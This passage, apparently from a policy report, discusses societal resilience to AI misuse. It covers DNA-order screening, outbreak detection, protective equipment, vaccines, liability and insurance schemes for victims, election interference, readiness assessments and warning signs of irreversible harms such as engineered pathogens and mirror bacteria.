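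### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. To screen an order, the company compares it with known dangerous sequences and checks that the customer is legitimate before sending anything. Screening is the main barrier before release that doesn't depend on controlling AI models, because an attacker still has to obtain physical material, however good a model's advice is. Esvelt estimated that secure and universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than 100-fold.

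Screening of synthetic DNA orders is far from universal. In the United States, rules issued in 2024 made it a condition of federal research funding, and a new policy replaced them on 5 November 2026. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative explains the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that a government institute has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

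Private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal money don't have to comply. This leaves a serious gap in protection against AI misuse, since a lone attacker is unlikely to hold a federal grant. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier that sells only to private customers can save money by screening no one.

Congress could close the gap. In January, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would require the Commerce Department to write rules on DNA synthesis. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill so that screening covers every supplier that sells to American or foreign customers. Neither bill had passed by mid-November. Support for a law is unusually broad. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed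 an open letter calling for one, as did leaders of companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Suppliers that screen orders have a commercial reason to want a law, because they now compete with firms that don't.

An American law would still leave out much of the market. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA-synthesis providers at about 34 percent and recommends that the two governments discuss screening in their AI talks. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American requirements could spread through trade, since foreign firms may have to screen to sell to American customers. That might work for large exporters, but it gives firms with only local customers no reason to screen.

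It is unclear what share of suppliers screen today. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set a target of more than 80 percent screening both orders and customers by 2030. They also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might let a bad order through. If 80 percent of suppliers screen and report suspicious orders, an attacker who has to guess has an 80 percent chance of alerting the authorities on the first attempt. But if the attacker knows which suppliers don't screen, the other 80 percent offer almost no protection.

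Screening software also needs regular updates. Hindustan Times describes a study published in *Science* in October 2025, in which some AI-redesigned proteins got past the software in computer tests. The researchers hadn't shown that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies issued fixes before the paper appeared. It is encouraging that defenders worked ahead of attackers here, but someone has to pay for the next round of tests and make sure every supplier installs the fixes.

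### Finding an outbreak early

If an attacker gets past these barriers, the response depends on several defences. The times in this table are rough.

| Defence | Preparation beforehand | Delay once an outbreak starts | Outbreak it handles worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing wastewater and patient samples | Years, for a wide network | Days to weeks | One that doubles before laboratories can report |
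| Protective equipment | Years to develop and stockpile | Days, if stocks are nearby | A hidden one, because few people put the equipment on |
| Cleaner indoor air | Years to install | None | One that spreads mainly at home or by close contact |
| Tests | Years, to build flexible factories | Weeks to design, months to make in bulk | One in which people infect others before they test positive |
| Treatments | Years, for a new drug | Little, if an existing drug works | A fast one that no existing drug treats |
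| Vaccines | Years of research on related diseases | 326 days for COVID-19; the target is 100 | A fast one |

Doctors usually discover an outbreak when patients with unusual symptoms come to hospital. This would detect a Wildfire pandemic, though perhaps too late. In a Stealth pandemic, infected people may think they have a cold, and laboratories rarely sequence samples from patients with colds.

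Esvelt's alternative is to sequence all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and aircraft. Most of it comes from harmless microbes. Analysts look for any fragment that becomes exponentially more common, whatever its source, especially in several places at once. Every pandemic must grow this way at first, so the method can find an agent that nobody has seen before. Tests for particular sequences are more sensitive but find only what their designers expected, so they are more useful for mapping the spread of a known outbreak.

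Esvelt estimated in 2022 that monitoring all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and a basic network of airports worldwide might cost only tens of millions. He expected both figures to fall as sequencing became cheaper. Nothing on that scale existed then. American health officials began testing arriving travellers for new COVID-19 variants in 2021 and later added aircraft wastewater, but only at a few airports and mainly for known diseases.

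Extra spending on sequencing gives less extra warning when an outbreak spreads fast. A laboratory that sequences ten times as much material can detect an agent when it is about a tenth as common, which is 3.3 doublings earlier. That is 23 days' extra warning if cases double every week, but less than 12 if they double every 3.5 days. In the faster outbreak, a week lost to shipping and analysis could use up most of that extra warning.

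An early warning also has to persuade people. Suppose sequencing detects a fast-spreading virus that experts think will cause severe illness in three years, but no one is in hospital yet. A government would have to impose unpopular restrictions to prevent deaths that might occur after the next election, and the experts could be wrong. Gopal and colleagues propose recruiting respected doctors and scientists beforehand to examine the evidence and explain it to the public. That may help, but during COVID-19 many people rejected expert advice even while hospitals were full.

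### Protecting essential workers

Ordinary N95 masks are meant to block 95 percent of small particles. Gopal and colleagues report that the masks blocked 79 to 90 percent of coronavirus particles when worn correctly, and as little as 57 percent when worn loosely.

Even a mask that blocks 90 percent of particles may not be enough for someone who is exposed every day. Suppose an unprotected worker has a 5 percent chance of infection per shift (an invented figure) and that the risk falls in proportion to the number of particles inhaled. With the mask, the risk is 0.5 percent per shift, but over 100 shifts it adds up to 39 percent. Few people would accept that risk for a disease that kills a third of the people it infects. Gopal and colleagues estimate that breathing only air from a high-grade filter reduces the risk nearly 10,000-fold, which would bring the total over 100 shifts down to about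 0.05 percent.

Powered respirators, which pump filtered air to the wearer's face, can already come close to this, but they are expensive, noisy and often uncomfortable. Gopal and colleagues want a version that anyone can wear for long hours without training, leaves the face visible and costs about $200. When Esvelt wrote in 2022, nobody had developed cost-effective equipment of this kind, though he thought it needed no fundamental advance.

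The total cost depends on who counts as essential. Food, water, energy, distribution and law enforcement employ about 4.6 percent of Americans, and adding healthcare and critical manufacturing brings the share to just over 10 percent. Equipping all of these workers at $200 each would cost about $7 billion. This is a modest sum for a national government, but the estimate depends on manufacturers reaching the target price and leaves out storage and replacement.

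If stocks ran short, Gopal and colleagues would give them to food and power workers before doctors and nurses, because everyone depends on food while most people could survive without medical care. This order follows from the aim of preventing collapse. It would be wrong in a less extreme pandemic, since society would survive anyway and healthcare workers face the most exposure. Governments therefore need to decide in advance how to tell which kind of pandemic they are facing.

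### Cleaning indoor air

Ventilation, filters and germicidal lamps, unlike masks, work without anyone changing their behaviour, so they can reduce the spread of a disease that nobody has noticed or that many people refuse to take seriously.

Strong ventilation can reduce the spread of airborne disease. Airliners replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour when the system is running, and passengers had a much lower risk of catching COVID-19 there than in other indoor spaces. But such a system is expensive to install in an office or school, and it is often noisy.

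Far-ultraviolet lamps may be easier to install. Conventional germicidal lamps can injure the skin and eyes, so they have to point away from the occupied part of a room. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength, which penetrates living tissue much less, and it appears to be harmless. According to Esvelt's summary, overhead lamps remove more than 90 percent of airborne and surface pathogens within seconds. In an actual building, the benefit would depend on where the lamps are and how the air moves. The lamps also produce some ozone, so rooms would still need ventilation.

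Clean air alone is rarely enough to stop an outbreak. If half of all infections happen in public buildings and better air prevents 80 percent of those, R falls by 40 percent. That would end an outbreak with an R of 1.5 by lowering it to 0.9, but an outbreak with an R of 2.5 would keep growing, though more slowly, because R would fall only to 1.5.

Most buildings don't have such systems, and installing them widely would take years. But they would be useful even without an attack. Common infectious diseases cost the American economy about $300 billion in 2017, or roughly $2,000 per worker. If cleaner air prevented a tenth of that, it would save about $200 per worker each year. Some employers might then pay for the systems themselves, though they would be unlikely to pay for a stockpile of respirators.

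### Tests, treatments and vaccines

Tests let infected people isolate before they infect others. Esvelt thinks daily testing of a whole population could control most outbreaks if the test detects infection before people are most contagious and most infected people stay home. Tracing contacts after a positive result is slower. People often pass on influenza about two and a half days after catching it, so a test result that takes two days leaves almost no time to warn their contacts.

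Treatments could help immediately if a suitable drug already existed. They matter most in a Stealth pandemic, when researchers might have a year or more to find a drug before severe illness begins. Gopal and colleagues compare such a treatment to the drugs that now hold off AIDS indefinitely. Hope of a treatment would also give people a reason to get tested.

Vaccines ended the worst of COVID-19 and saved an estimated 20 million lives in 2021. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first vaccine to complete large trials on 2 December, 326 days later. Vaccines took 586 days from the sequence's publication to reach a billion people.

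In 2021, the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. How much this would help depends on how quickly infections double. If an outbreak began with 100 infections and doubled every week, about 2 million people would be infected after 100 days, and a vaccine could still protect nearly everyone else. If it doubled every 3.5 days without slowing, everyone in the world would be infected in about 92 days. The Omicron variant of COVID-19 came closer to the second case, infecting about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its discovery. An attacker could make an outbreak spread even faster by releasing an agent in several cities at once.

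Esvelt and Gopal conclude from this that countries can't rely on vaccines against the worst pandemics, which is right if nothing else slows the outbreak. But if masks, tests and cleaner air lengthened the doubling time from 3.5 days to 14, only about 14,000 people would be infected after 100 days, and the vaccine would arrive in time for almost everyone. The case for rapid vaccines is therefore strongest in a country that also has these defences.

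The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), published in January, found the mission's target "not yet achievable in many areas". Research funding had fallen again for tests, treatments and vaccines, and the United States had closed programmes on new vaccines and antiviral drugs. For tests, the main obstacles included access to samples, inconsistent regulations and weak commercial incentives. Treatments were in the worst position. The secretariat's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* found that most candidate products were stuck in phase 1, the first stage of human trials.

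African countries were expanding vaccine production and improving their regulators, and Rwanda had written the mission's commitments into its national plan. But the systems for coordinating a rapid response remained under-tested, and the secretariat is due to close in March 2027.

### Whether there is time to prepare

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues for preparing during the "adaptation buffer", the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Toner, an AI policy researcher, suggests using this period for measures such as DNA screening, disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment and faster vaccines. She thought it had already begun for AI that can help novices produce known pathogens.

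Practical obstacles in the laboratory could make the buffer longer. The 2025 trial with novices fits this view, since AI did not increase the number who completed the main tasks. Automation hasn't removed the need for skilled people. When OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to make a protein more cheaply, people still had to keep the laboratory running.

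But some of these obstacles, observed in 2025, may disappear before a country can refit its buildings. An analysis by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, examined the trial participants' questions and the models' answers. The answers were often incorrect, which suggests that the novices' lack of practical experience was not the only barrier. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a more accurate model could help novices even if their own skills stayed the same.

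Tests, emergency vaccines and wastewater sequencing start to help only after people have been exposed, which is the argument against relying on them. Wastewater sequencing can find an agent only after somebody has caught it and shed it. In the earlier example with a doubling time of 3.5 days, thousands of people would be infected within three weeks, and some of them would die however well the response went. Two other defences can act earlier: DNA screening can stop an attack before release, and clean air can prevent some of the first infections.

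The two claims are compatible because one is about how soon an attack might come and the other is about what happens afterwards. The obstacles make it worth starting on defences now, but they help only if governments build those defences. Suppose the annual chance of a major human-caused epidemic is 1.5 percent, the experts' estimate for a world with more capable AI and no new safeguards. A country that needs ten years to prepare has a 14 percent chance of facing such an epidemic before it is ready. If it prepares in five years, the chance is about 7 percent.

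Governments also need to fund defenses that work early in an attack. Esvelt pointed out that an American pandemic plan requested over two-thirds of its funds for medical research and products. These help against natural diseases, but most would reach people weeks or months after an attack began. Moving some of that money to screening, air cleaning and protective equipment would better protect the people an attack reaches first.

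## Compensating victims and keeping institutions working

Someone who causes billions of dollars of damage will almost never be able to pay for it. The Seoul extortion group is known to have taken only about $226, so its victims can't expect to recover much by suing its members. Other attackers stay anonymous or live in countries that won't extradite them. The victims bear the loss unless an insurer, an AI developer or the state covers part of it.

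The money also has to arrive in time. When the 2024 attack stopped Change Healthcare from passing on insurance claims, many hospitals and clinics lost no equipment but ran short of cash. The American government advanced them more than $3 billion in Medicare payments, and Change's owner lent about $9 billion without interest. A court award years later would not have covered that month's wages, so institutions need quick loans to stay open as well as compensation for permanent losses.

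### Liability and compulsory insurance

The case for making AI developers liable is that they can often prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else, such as by closing a suspicious account, and will try harder if failure costs them money. But courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime unless the company should have foreseen it. The victim also has to show which model the attacker used, which would be hard with a tool like ARTEX that connects to several companies' models.

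Liability is also a weak incentive when the possible damage exceeds everything the developer owns. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets releases a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can lose at most $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes letting courts award punitive damages in cases about smaller harms, to charge developers for having risked disasters they could never pay for. Courts would have to estimate how likely those disasters were, even though they didn't happen.

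Governments could instead require developers to carry insurance, as drivers must. Victims could then count on some money, and insurers could charge careless developers more. Britain's motor insurers also fund a body that compensates people injured by untraced hit-and-run drivers. A similar fund could compensate victims of anonymous attackers. But while motor insurers can base prices on millions of past crashes, AI insurers have almost no disasters to learn from and have sold little cover so far. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower.

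### The nuclear and terrorism schemes

The United States has already dealt with two dangers that insurers would not cover alone. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear power site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, no matter whose plant failed. With about 95 reactors, this adds roughly $15 billion. Above that total, the companies owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to provide further help. The operators have never had to make these shared payments. Even the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers only about $71 million.

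Each nuclear operator may have to pay for the others' accidents, so it has a reason to care how they run their plants. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own institute to inspect reactors. If AI developers pooled liability in a similar way, they might also watch one another, and victims would not have to prove which model an attacker had used.

Regulators know where every reactor is and can bill its owner, but they could not easily collect from a foreign company that publishes open weights or from the person who wrote ARTEX. Collecting the full nuclear pool would also take more than six years, because the law limits what operators must pay each year to about $25 million per reactor.

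The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) uses taxpayers' money instead. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001, and Congress passed the act in 2002 to bring it back. Insurers must offer the cover to businesses, and the government shares the largest losses. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines of business. If the industry's losses exceed $200 million, the government then pays 80 percent of that insurer's remaining losses, up to a total of $100 billion a year. It can later recover some of this through a surcharge on policies.

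The government's share depends heavily on how many insurers share the loss. Suppose an attack causes $10 billion of insured damage, and each insurer had $5 billion in relevant premiums the year before, which makes its deductible $1 billion. If five insurers share the loss equally, each owes $2 billion. Each pays the first billion and 20 percent of the second, so together the insurers pay $6 billion and the government pays $4 billion. If 20 insurers share the same loss equally, each owes $500 million, which is below the deductible, so the government pays nothing.

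TRIA would also not cover many kinds of AI misuse. It applies only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism, roughly a dangerous act intended to coerce the public or influence the government. An attack that wrecks hospital computers for money would probably not qualify. No Treasury Secretary has ever certified an attack, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that the programme can apply to cyber insurance, but it does not help victims who lack that insurance.

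Governments sometimes help victims even when no scheme exists for doing so. In 2025, a cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks, and the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan so that the company could keep paying its suppliers. The carmaker reportedly had no cyber insurance at the time. Such rescues protect jobs, but large companies may buy less insurance if they expect to be rescued, and a small clinic can't assume it would get the same help.

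### An illustrative $10 billion loss

A country could combine these arrangements in layers. Suppose one person uses an AI agent to destroy data at thousands of hospitals and businesses, causing $10 billion of damage, about as much as NotPetya caused worldwide. The figures in the table are invented.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductibles | Victims | $1 billion | $1 billion |
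| Private insurance, up to the policies' limits | Insurers | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Industry pool of 20 companies, up to $150 million each | AI developers | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Public backstop, 80 percent of the remaining $4 billion | Taxpayers | $3.2 billion | $9.2 billion |
| The rest | Victims | $0.8 billion | $10 billion |

Private insurance pays nothing above the first $3 billion of losses. The pool and the backstop reduce the victims' share of the loss from $8 billion to $1.8 billion. The $2 billion from insurers may be too high. Parametrix, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, expected cyber policies to cover only 10 to 20 percent of the $5.4 billion that the faulty CrowdStrike update cost large American companies.

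A second attack of the same size in the same year would be harder to absorb. If each developer's $150 million were an annual limit, the first attack would have emptied the pool. Even if insurers paid their $2 billion again, the losses reaching the backstop would rise from $4 billion to $7 billion. Taxpayers would pay $5.6 billion, and victims would bear $2.4 billion.

Repeated losses matter even when none is a national disaster. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) considers plausible AI incidents that each cost millions to billions of dollars. Enough of them could cancel much of what a country gains from AI. Jackson argues that a country that adopts AI later but manages the damage better could therefore overtake one that adopted it first.

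### What insurers exclude

The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion on its property insurance after the NotPetya malware disabled its computers in 2017. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and Western governments blamed Russia for the attack. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The judges held that the exclusion applied to military action, not to an attack that spread through civilian accounting software. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack, a delay that a less wealthy company might not have survived.

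Since March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. A lone attacker's victims should still be able to claim, but the insurer may first want to confirm that no government was involved, which can take time, as in the South Korean bank attacks.

AI exclusions are newer. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for some policies that protect directors and professionals. These exclusions mainly affect companies sued over AI. A hospital hit by an attack would normally claim on its own cyber policy, whose coverage doesn't usually depend on which tools the attacker used. But if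 the hospital sued an uninsured AI developer, it might win and still collect little. Insurers can pay for one large failure, but they worry that a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

Lawmakers have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would let people sue developers under product liability law. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced another that would shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how their models work. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive that year. A separate EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, that reaches the market from 9 December 2026. Victims need not prove negligence, and a manufacturer is still liable if a criminal exploited the defect. But only individuals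 can claim compensation, not hospitals or companies, and it is unclear whether a model is defective merely because someone can get it to help with a crime. None of these measures would create a pool or a backstop for compensating victims.

### Fraud, fabricated media and elections

The layers suit a few thousand organisations with large, documented losses, but they suit small harms spread across the public much less well, because a victim who has lost £50 won't hire a lawyer.

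Reimbursement by banks works better for fraud. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people whom scammers trick into sending money within the country, up to £85,000 and normally within five working days. The victim's bank and the receiving bank split the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers. A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent. It can also deduct up to £100 from each refund, except for vulnerable customers, so in the earlier example of a fraudster who takes £50 from each of 100,000 people, the banks could leave nearly the whole loss with the victims.

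American law mostly requires banks to refund payments the customer didn't authorise, but not payments a scammer persuaded the customer to make. When a scammer uses a convincing fake voice to persuade a customer to pay, the loss therefore falls on the customer rather than the bank. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to make payment firms refund customers whom criminals deceive by impersonating the firm. Online platforms that knowingly left up fraudulent material would be liable to the payment firms.

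Refunds can't repair the harm from fabricated images. Removing the images can shorten the harm, though it can't undo it. Since May 2026, the American Take It Down Act of 2025 has required platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request.

The three main remedies for election interference are punishment, correction and a repeated vote. In January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a fake recording of President Biden's voice that urged them not to vote in the primary. The magician who made it said it took him about 20 minutes and cost $1. Officials exposed the fake before the polls opened, which was probably the most useful response. Regulators later fined Kramer $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges, and a fine can't restore the vote of anyone who stayed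 home because of the recording.

Even a timely correction can fix a false belief without changing people's opinion of the politician involved. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues tested fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims during the 2016 American campaign. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him hardly changed. Similarly, a voter may accept that a candidate's confession was fake and still trust the candidate less.

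In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election two days before the runoff. Intelligence services had described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate, Călin Georgescu, which officials linked to a foreign state rather than a lone attacker. Romania held a new election five months after the annulment and barred Georgescu from running. Another nationalist, George Simion, lost the new runoff and asked the court to annul that result too, but it refused. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned that courts should annul elections only in exceptional cases and not on classified intelligence alone. A rerun can give a country a president with a valid mandate, but people who think the first vote was stolen from them may trust the second even less.

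### Assessing whether a country is ready

A government could look for such weaknesses before an attack. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring three things. Vulnerability refers to background conditions, such as how much a country relies on online services. Coping capacity is what the country can use straight after an attack, such as emergency teams and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity refers to longer-term improvements, such as training more security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The prototype framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks.

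Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data. About 30 percent of Australian businesses with at least ten employees had suffered a cyber incident, compared with an average of about 20 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6. It was in the top tier of one international cybersecurity index, yet only 15 percent of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024.

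The assessment of Australia's resilience gave no overall verdict, because it neither defined an adequate level of resilience nor collected comparable data for other countries. It could only suggest improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and better government security. Some of its measures were also crude. For example, it estimated the supply of security professionals from the number of developers on GitHub, most of whom do other work.

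Much of their health data came from the Global Health Security Index. Its 2019 edition ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, but both suffered badly from COVID-19. After adjusting for age and under-reporting, a later study found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, though the United States remained an exception. Such scores may therefore be informative on average but misleading for a particular country.

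The prototype doesn't measure insurance cover or how soon victims get paid. Both would be easy to add. For example, a government could estimate what share of a $10 billion cyber loss insurance would cover today, and how many weeks a small hospital would wait for payment.

Companies also affect how well society copes. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapted the framework to businesses that supply AI agents. They wrote 16 indicators and found 142 relevant passages in 21 public Microsoft documents. Coverage was strongest where resilience also helps sell products, such as security software and controls on what each agent may access. It was weaker on commitments that could cost the company money, such as emergency shutdowns, public incident reports and help for people its agents harm. The documents often used the word "remediation",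 but generally to mean fixing a computer problem rather than compensating someone.

Simons and colleagues chose Microsoft partly because it publishes so much, which makes the gaps more informative than they would be at a secretive company. But a company's publications may leave out some of what it does and include promises it doesn't keep. The study is also more about agents that fail or cause unintended harm than about criminals who misuse them. Nobody has yet shown that companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents. Simons and colleagues suggest testing this next.

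### Slow attribution and unclear authority

Documents and statistics can't show whether officials would act in time, so RAND examined this in seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, described in *Infinite Potential*. Former officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers played senior members of the American government. In the scenario, China runs a disinformation campaign that exploits public anger about AI and job losses and escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

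The players struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attacks were hard to tell apart. State and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. RAND recommends clarifying in advance which agency has authority and who leads when a campaign crosses state lines.

These findings are the judgements of people in a fictional crisis, and one person would have far fewer resources than China. But slow attribution could be just as big a problem with a lone attacker, and it would delay payments as well as decisions. An insurer may need to know whether a state was involved, and the Treasury may need to know the attacker's motive. A government could avoid much of this delay by lending money to hospitals at once and deciding afterwards which insurer or fund should repay it.

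The players also thought that hostile stories succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the stories were convincing. If they were right, correcting the stories faster would help less than planners hope, and a government that quickly admits its mistakes and pays the victims might limit the damage to trust. The games didn't test whether such a response would work.

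### The evidence gap and the money

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested", and warns that what works in one place may not work in another with a different language or level of wealth. According to Simons and colleagues' summary, the report also argues that people underinvest in resilience because the benefits are spread so widely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that unknown future incidents are difficult to prepare for.

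Governments could still test the more ordinary measures. For example, a government that plans to give offline backups to 2,000 clinics but can equip only 1,000 this year could choose the first 1,000 at random, then have every clinic rehearse the loss of its computers. The difference in recovery time between the two groups would show how much the backups helped, at little extra cost.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is the largest announced source of money for resilience. Its announcements mix long-term promises, plans and actual payments.

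| Sum | What it is for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion, announced in October 2025 | AI resilience and life sciences together | Pledged, with no deadline |
| At least $1 billion within a year, announced in March 2026 | Four programmes, one of them AI resilience | Planned; includes early spending from the $25 billion |
| More than $130 million, announced later in 2026 | AI resilience | The foundation was still finalising the grants |
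| About $1 billion over eight months to December 2026 | All programmes | Approved; several hundred million dollars paid |
| About $41 million in 2025 | All programmes | Provided |

It is unclear how much the OpenAI Foundation has spent on resilience. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the $25 billion has no time frame. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* sets out the plan for the first $1 billion but gives no separate sum for resilience. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* gives the $130 million figure, which is about half a percent of the $25 billion. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* gives the figures for approved and paid grants but doesn't divide them by programme. Some of the foundation's other grants clearly have a different purpose, such as the $50 million that OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces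 for 163 American non-profits that provide local services, arts and journalism.

OpenAI, separately from the foundation, committed another $1 billion in September 2026 to help defend essential services such as water utilities and community banks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* describes this as subsidised access to OpenAI's security tools, training and technical support. How much this helps a small utility depends partly on what OpenAI charges and whether the utility has staff to use the tools.

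Zaremba lists the OpenAI Foundation's priorities for resilience as biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. These could prevent or limit harm, but none is a fund for compensating victims. The foundation's wealth would also be an unreliable source of compensation after an AI disaster. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, but a disaster that made investors abandon AI companies would shrink that stake just as victims needed help.

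## Identifying misuse too severe to leave to recovery

Backups, vaccines and insurance help only if society still works well enough to use them. Some AI misuse could do such severe or lasting damage that society no longer would. Governments and developers would have to prevent this misuse, so they need a way to recognise it beforehand.

### Five warning signs

No regulator has an official list of such signs, but five follow fairly directly from what makes a harm correctable.

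1. The harm spreads by itself. Arresting the attacker doesn't end an epidemic, because each patient can infect others.
2. Nobody can reverse it. Engineers can rebuild a wiped server, but nobody can revive the dead or remove an invasive species that has reached every continent.
3. It outruns the response. A countermeasure that takes 100 days does nothing for the people an attack reaches in 30.
4. It destroys the means of recovery. A hospital whose attacker wipes the backups as well as the records may need months to recover instead of days.
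5. It removes the people and institutions able to correct it. A court can annul a stolen election only if the judges can still meet and officials still obey them.

Losing institutions can be harder to recover from than losing equipment. A country with ruined power stations can still decide to rebuild them, but a country under a dictator may have no way to remove him, even if its power stations work well.

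A single sign can justify relying on prevention, but only if the harm could also exceed what the society accepts. One sign can be enough because people have to complete every stage of correction, and being good at repairs doesn't help much if nobody can stop the harm. The size of the harm matters because some harms show a sign without threatening a society's ability to cope. For example, every murder is irreversible, and a computer worm that only displays a joke spreads by itself.

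A harm that spreads by itself can become unmanageable after one day's delay if it starts spreading faster than responders can contain it. Suppose a worm starts on 100 computers and the number infected grows by half each day, while technicians can clean 1,000 a day. Once more than 2,000 computers are infected, the worm infects new ones faster than the technicians can clean them. If they start on day 7, they face about 1,700 infected computers and clear them all within a week. If they start on day 8, they face about 2,600 and fall further behind every day. If the harm is also irreversible, as deaths are, stopping the spread later doesn't undo the damage already done.

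The other especially bad combination is a harm that is irreversible and also removes whoever could have corrected it. It may kill few people at first, but it has no obvious end.

### Engineered pathogens

A highly transmissible and lethal engineered pathogen is the clearest case for prevention. It spreads by itself, potentially faster than even a fast vaccine programme can respond, and it could also disable essential services. Good preparation would reduce the harm, but it could not reverse the deaths that still occurred.

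This judgement is about severity, not likelihood. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article listed by Homeland Security News Wire, Matt Field found that many hurdles remain to developing a biological weapon with AI. One expert he quoted expected the risk to be much higher within a year unless somebody intervened.

### Mirror organisms

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. No mirror organism exists, and an ordinary bacterium could not evolve into one, but scientists might eventually build one.

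In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which some of them had long hoped to do. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explained that immune systems recognise microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond only weakly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the creatures that eat bacteria might not eat it. It could therefore spread through the environment like an invasive species with few predators. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

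They also concluded that after a release, antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy such measures throughout the world's ecosystems. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) similarly concludes that developing and supplying treatments for humans would be extremely difficult, and that doing the same for every affected species would probably be impossible. Creating a mirror bacterium that can't survive outside the laboratory would also be unsafe, because laboratories have accidents and somebody could later remove the safeguard.

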